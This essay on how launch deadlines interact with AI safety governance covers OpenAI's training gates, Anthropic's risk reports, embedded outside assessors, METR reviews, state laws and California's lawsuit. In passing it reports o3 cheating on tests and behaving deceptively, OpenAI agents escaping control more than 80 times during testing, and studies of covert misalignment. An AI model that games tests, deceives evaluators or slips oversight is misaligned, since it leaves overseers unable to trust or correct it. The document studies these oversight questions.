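Missing the date by three days and saying so was probably better than meeting it with weaker tests. It is less reassuring that Anthropic broke a safety rule and then relaxed it, as NASA did with foam. Unlike NASA, Anthropic published the breach and gave a reason connected with the quality of the evidence. It is harder to say whether six months was the right new interval, since a longer interval gives testers more time but also lets a new danger go unassessed for longer.

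Anthropic adjusted its timing again in July 2026, when it introduced the coverage date. A Risk Report now describes the situation on that date and is published later, much as company accounts describe the finances on one date and appear some time afterwards. Previously, Anthropic might have had to add very recent developments to a report at short notice. The change should make the reports more thorough but slightly out of date.

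A report deadline is also easier to miss than a launch date because no customers are waiting and no sales depend on it. A week's delay does the company little harm beyond embarrassment. But people also hurry for reasons other than money. Drug regulators, for example, approved more medicines in December although no rule required them to. Anthropic's range of three to six months helps because a team can aim for the fifth month and keep the sixth in reserve.

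Deadlines can also help safety work. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a list of safety goals. In February 2026, the company set a goal of becoming better by January 1, 2027 at finding ways past its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared the results with those of bounties it had run between April and September.

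Anthropic judged its own success, as OpenAI did with its research intern. But Anthropic had said in advance that it would compare its results with those of outsiders, which makes the goal harder to redefine. A goal like this uses the pressure of a deadline to get safety work the staff and computing power that might otherwise go to the next launch. Anthropic calls these goals public targets rather than firm commitments, and says it will try not to lower one simply because it can't meet it.

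### Gates before training and internal use

Companies can also require evidence of safety long before a launch. By the final weeks, executives have spent the money, trained the model and made promises, so a refusal would lose the company the most. Refusing before training would lose less, though reserved chips may stand idle. Requiring evidence early also addresses the risk that a model escapes or does damage during development, which testing at the end cannot undo.

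The September 2026 guidelines from OpenAI put a gate of this kind before frontier reinforcement learning. The long-term aim is for the required documents to form a "safety case", an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes the process:

1. The team running the training sets out how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
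2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice president, and each can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
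5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in the leader's performance review. This addresses a problem that a veto does not, which is that people rewarded only for finishing a run have little reason to look for faults in it.

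The dissent report should make it harder to drop a test unnoticed, because somebody outside the team is looking for what is missing. The automatic pause also sets the right default, because training stops if everyone is too busy to respond to an alert. However, the pause catches alerts that people ignore, not ones they misjudge, so it might not have helped before the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's staff looked into an alert and let the test continue.

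A company could evade such gates by deciding that a run isn't "frontier", by dividing it into smaller runs, or by copying most of the safety case from the previous model. Early gates can also create another deadline. If thousands of chips are free from Monday, the team will want its documents approved by Friday. A reviewer who can reassign the chips to other work in the meantime, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra, is under less pressure to approve them.

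OpenAI said in September that it was putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training. This is how a gate should work, with work resuming because conditions have changed rather than because a fixed pause has ended.

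Written policies have included early checkpoints for longer. METR found in December 2025 that eight of 12 published safety policies gave conditions for halting development, and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. If a model has a High level of hacking ability, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires protections against its misbehavior before large-scale internal use. The framework also commits the company to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Starting early makes the safeguards less likely to be unfinished at launch.

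OpenAI's separate governance framework mainly covers models released outside the company. It covers internal use only in some cases, to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Most of what happens before training therefore still depends on rules that OpenAI can rewrite.

### Slack and deadlines that managers re-examine

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to match its deadlines to its resources and to keep checking the risk the deadlines added, but did not ask it to give them up.

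Managers can plan slack using the delays to earlier models as a guide. Suppose an AI developer's last ten builds overran by 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 weeks. The average is 2.8 weeks, but three weeks of slack would have been enough for only seven of the ten builds. Four weeks would have been enough for eight, and six weeks for nine. Few developers have ten comparable builds, which is a reason to allow more slack.

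Spare time in a schedule protects testing only if nobody uses it for something else. Engineers who know they have four spare weeks will find features to add, and an executive may promise customers an earlier launch. NASA's schedule for the space station module Node 2 had spare time when managers approved it but none by December 2002. An AI developer could put the head of testing in charge of the spare weeks, so that the development team has to ask for them and explain why it needs them.

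Re-examining the deadline addresses a different kind of shortcut, a series of small cuts that nobody would approve all at once. NASA's monthly briefings counted the days left before the Node 2 launch. Managers following the Board's advice would also have listed the tests they had dropped to save time and compared the total with the original plan. At an AI developer, that might mean asking every two weeks what testers have shortened or postponed since the first schedule, and whether the launch is still worth it.

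This rule is the easiest to satisfy with paperwork, because a manager can report at every meeting that the risk is acceptable. The managers who assured investigators that there was no undue pressure at NASA would probably have done so. The check is stronger if testers answer the questions themselves and someone other than the launch manager decides whether the answers are good enough.

### Rules that change with the competition

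A timing rule protects a safety standard only while the standard stays where it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competition into theirs.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival makes a high-risk release, but only in the same area of risk, such as biology or hacking. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the release, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and share information to show that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's.

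The last condition stops two companies from endlessly using each other's cuts to justify more of their own, but it also ties OpenAI's minimum standard to its least careful rival. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a bad release makes the risk added by later ones seem smaller. Suppose a rival's model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5%. If OpenAI's weaker safeguards would add another half a percentage point, that is a tenth of the existing risk, though it would have been half before the rival's release.

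Competitors' models can affect an ordinary launch decision too. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the risk already present from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require a public announcement for that step.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its protections reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

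Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found the old thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and had turned their attention to competitiveness, and that some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

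Anthropic argued mainly that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the latest models. It loosened its commitment because it expected this problem, which it acknowledged had not yet occurred.

Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises delay in two situations, both involving models that can fully automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when executives will be under the most pressure to keep a launch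 date. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The change can reasonably be defended, because a promise that a company can't keep is likely to fail in the week before a launch, when nobody has time to think about a replacement. It is more honest to admit in advance that the promise can't be kept. Anthropic also added a safeguard that requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The November delay also shows that the company will sometimes do more than its policy firmly promises. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2, so the company had not needed to rewrite the policy to wait.

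Both companies can apply a weaker rule as soon as they announce it. OpenAI's clause includes no waiting period, and Anthropic may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, once the board has approved it. A notice period would make it harder to change a rule to speed up a late launch. If a weaker standard could take effect only three months after publication, a company that was four weeks behind would gain nothing by adopting it.

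## Checks by outside assessors, regulators and courts

OpenAI and Anthropic can each rewrite their own safety rules and decide how much of their testing the public sees. Outside assessors, officials and judges don't have careers at these companies to protect, and they may question assumptions that everyone inside shares. But most of them can't stop a launch, and they often depend on the companies for evidence.

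### Time and access for outside testers

Until recently, outside testing often began with the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Assessors who start this late must work to the developer's launch date. If development runs two weeks over and the launch doesn't move, they lose two weeks of testing, as do the company's own testers.

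METR had limited time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and said that longer testing usually gives more comprehensive results, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check a major upcoming release. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

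Even in that short time, METR found that o3 had a "high propensity" to cheat on tests to raise its score, and Apollo saw deceptive behaviour too. These findings don't show that the testers had enough time, because a short test is most likely to find what a model does often and gives little evidence about rarer behaviour.

Outside testers have also had little freedom to warn the public before a launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, under which results from an unreleased model were confidential and testers needed written approval to publish. A tester who found a danger a week before launch could tell OpenAI, but needed its permission to tell anyone else. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

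Outsiders can have more influence if they are involved earlier. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone could download and modify, OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors how it had tried to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities. It changed its method in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others. The assessors reviewed OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own, which would have taken far more computing power.

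Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the July 2026 breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depended on how OpenAI monitored its models, which testers can't learn by questioning a model from outside.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

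| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sets its own priorities, within the access OpenAI agrees to |
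| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms of access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. They can study a handful of models, including at least one that is not for release, and read the models' unedited chains of thought. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

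Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's Slack messages.

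These limits matter more for schedule pressure than for most other subjects. Assessors can detect a model's cheating from its outputs, but they can learn that an executive refused a request for more time only from emails and conversations. Under these terms, the two employees who complained about unmonitored tests could have confided in Apollo only if OpenAI had already approved them. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

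A further limit is that Apollo can publish information from its conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how this affects its conclusions. Readers would then know that some evidence was missing, but not what it was.

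To limit conflicts of interest, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts and security risks before they start, and its protocols provide for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's pilot to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

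Transluce's terms give it no power to delay a launch or a training run. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report. This evidence could help with one of the committee's main weaknesses, its distance from the work.

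The pilots have their own timetables, so a late model doesn't automatically shorten them. But Transluce's terms don't require OpenAI to wait for Transluce's report before releasing a model. If OpenAI released one in the third week of a pilot, Transluce could finish its work properly but too late to inform that decision.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR reviewed this argument in October using the unredacted report.

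Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

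Outsiders can add findings like this, since the public report would have given readers a better impression of the monitoring than METR got from the private one. METR thought the risk was low because the model's abilities were limited. That argument becomes weaker with each more capable model, so Anthropic can't safely reuse it to save time on the next release.

METR's October review was fairly light because it relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR then had far greater access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning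 threshold.

METR published that finding on November 5, 16 weeks after the date it described. Anthropic could have trained or released other models in the meantime. A careful outside review can therefore correct the record and influence the next decision, but it is too slow to make a launch safer unless the developer waits for the review before launching.

Greater access also led to more redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what had been removed.

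Reviewers can also get a company to revise its argument. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report because it expected Anthropic to update the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed four companies together, using their most capable internal models. METR designed the assessment to be repeated regularly, independent of launches, so a company can't shorten it by bringing a release forward.

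Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside from an audit.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's blunt October review is some evidence that these ties don't stop it from criticising Anthropic. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because Anthropic chose how much access to give METR, and a company in a hurry could give it less.

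### The US government and GPT-5.6

A government is harder to ignore, even when it only makes a request. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before offering it more widely. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this period. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

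The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. The offices were worried about what people could do with a model this capable, particularly in cyberattacks. A staggered release gives the company time to watch how a few customers use the model before millions of people have access. This protects the public from some misuse, but the first launch date stays the same, so testers get no extra time before the first customers arrive. It also would not address a danger that arises inside the company.

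By August, OpenAI and Anthropic both faced a voluntary federal review process whose details the government had not published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Without published terms, outsiders can't tell how long reviewers get, which tests a model must pass, or what happens if a company refuses to wait. Federal reviewers could also face deadline pressure, as Food and Drug Administration staff did when they had to decide on drugs by fixed dates.

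The White House may have had more effect on outside access. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

### Disclosure laws and protection for employees

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report in which they summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

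The law makes it harder to launch a model and publish the safety report weeks later, as OpenAI did with Deep Research before the law existed. But the state does not approve the model, and the law sets no minimum time for testing. A company that has rushed its tests can meet the deadline by accurately reporting the limited testing it did. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

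The California law imposes fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of testing costs, a week's delay cost $1 million. At that rate, a company that considered only money would pay the maximum fine for a single violation rather than delay a launch by two weeks.

The law's protection for employees may do more to address hidden shortcuts. This protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide a way to report such concerns anonymously within the company.

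An employee who knows only that testing lasted one week may not qualify for whistleblower protection, because hurrying is not illegal. If the company's published framework promised more testing, the employee can point to a breach. A detailed framework therefore protects staff better than a vague one, which gives the company a reason to keep its promises vague.

Companies also have their own rules. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation, confirms that staff can go to government agencies and offers an anonymous hotline. But Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that firings at OpenAI show the danger of relying on companies to supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and so is informed but not neutral.

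New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the final law closer to California's, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. New York's general labour law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

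The European Union's written rules are stricter. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. The European Commission can demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers apply mostly after release, but the prospect of losing the European market gives companies a reason to finish their assessments before then. EU rules also protect employees who report breaches of the AI Act, including, in some cases of imminent danger, those who go straight to the public.

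The American state laws may not last in their present form. In October, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but that it had supported California's law when that was politically risky.

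### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July breach. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight and in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing while assuring the public that it kept strict control.

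California also describes the attack as the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development above safety. It accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the charge in a newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

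These are allegations, and the complaint's introduction does not connect the missing safeguards to any particular launch date. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state government has had trouble getting the records that would show whether a deadline mattered.

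In August, before the suit, OpenAI admitted making mistakes but did not admit knowingly accepting the danger to save time. The dispute over its motives could depend on internal messages, such as the executives' reported reply to the two employees who asked for better monitoring.

California bases its case on two older areas of law. Its unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public, and public nuisance law covers activities that endanger a community, such as pollution. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports the same two legal grounds. A court that found a nuisance could order OpenAI to end it, perhaps by monitoring every dangerous test, and executives could not waive that requirement to meet a launch date.

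### How liability changes the cost of waiting

Damages instead make a missed fault more expensive. In the earlier testing example, each fault cost $500,000 to fix before release and $4 million afterwards. An artificial deadline doubled the perceived cost of delay to $2 million a week and cut the best testing time from 12 weeks to 6.

Suppose the company also expects to pay an average of $3.5 million in damages for every fault it misses. Finding a fault before release then saves $7 million instead of $3.5 million. This offsets the doubled cost of delay, so the best testing time returns to 12 weeks.

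The expected payment depends on how likely the company is to have to pay. If only one missed fault in ten leads to a successful claim, each successful claim has to cost $35 million to have the same effect. The chance may be low. In the lawsuits over GPT-4o, for example, families have to prove that the model caused a death, not just that OpenAI hurried. The harm from the worst disasters could exceed the value of everything the company owns, so liability would be too weak a deterrent even if it were certain.

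Liability also comes years after the launch, when the executives who kept to the launch date may have left. When they decide whether to launch, the deadline is a few days away, and meeting or missing it affects their reputations immediately.

The prospect of a lawsuit can change how people behave before a launch. In a negligence case, an email asking for two more weeks of testing is strong evidence if the company refused and the extra testing would have found the fault. Executives who know this may grant the request. Or they may tell staff to stop putting such requests in writing, or avoid tests whose results would be awkward in court. Whistleblower protections and a duty to keep test records make both of these responses riskier.

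### Proposals for a shared pace

None of these checks removes the fear that a careful company will lose to a faster one. In the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios. In September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). OpenAI also planned to delay its stock market listing, which would postpone one source of pressure from investors.

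If every major developer agreed to wait, a launch date chosen only to beat a rival would lose its purpose. But each company would also have more to gain by launching early while the others waited. Suppose doing so is worth $100 million and getting caught costs $300 million. Cheating then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. The agreement therefore depends on whether companies can check that the others are keeping to it.

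Amodei called the embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment on pace, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The pilots at OpenAI can't yet provide that verification. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so Anthropic couldn't learn from its public report whether OpenAI was keeping to a limit on those models.

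Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean giving developers "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, instead of a fixed delay. Her approach suits the purpose better because different models need different amounts of testing, though it is much harder to verify. Outsiders with access to the right records can confirm that a company waited three months or stayed under a computing limit, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

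In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July breach, wants assessors to focus on producing and publishing evidence, so that scientists can judge it and companies can copy what works. Better evidence would also make a later agreement easier to write. However, Anthropic's redactions in November show how quickly publishing evidence conflicts with commercial secrecy.

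Cotra points out that companies also find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information with competitors in private. Antitrust law makes an agreement on pace even riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back products closely resembles one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

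Courts have been more tolerant of shared technical standards, so a common test that each company applies to its own models would probably be legally safer than an agreement not to launch before March. Companies can also lobby together for a law that makes all of them wait. This would avoid most of the antitrust problem because the government would impose the delay, and the law would also bind developers who refused to sign an agreement. Congress could instead exempt a narrow safety agreement from antitrust law, though it would need to stop the companies from using the exemption to fix prices or keep out new competitors.
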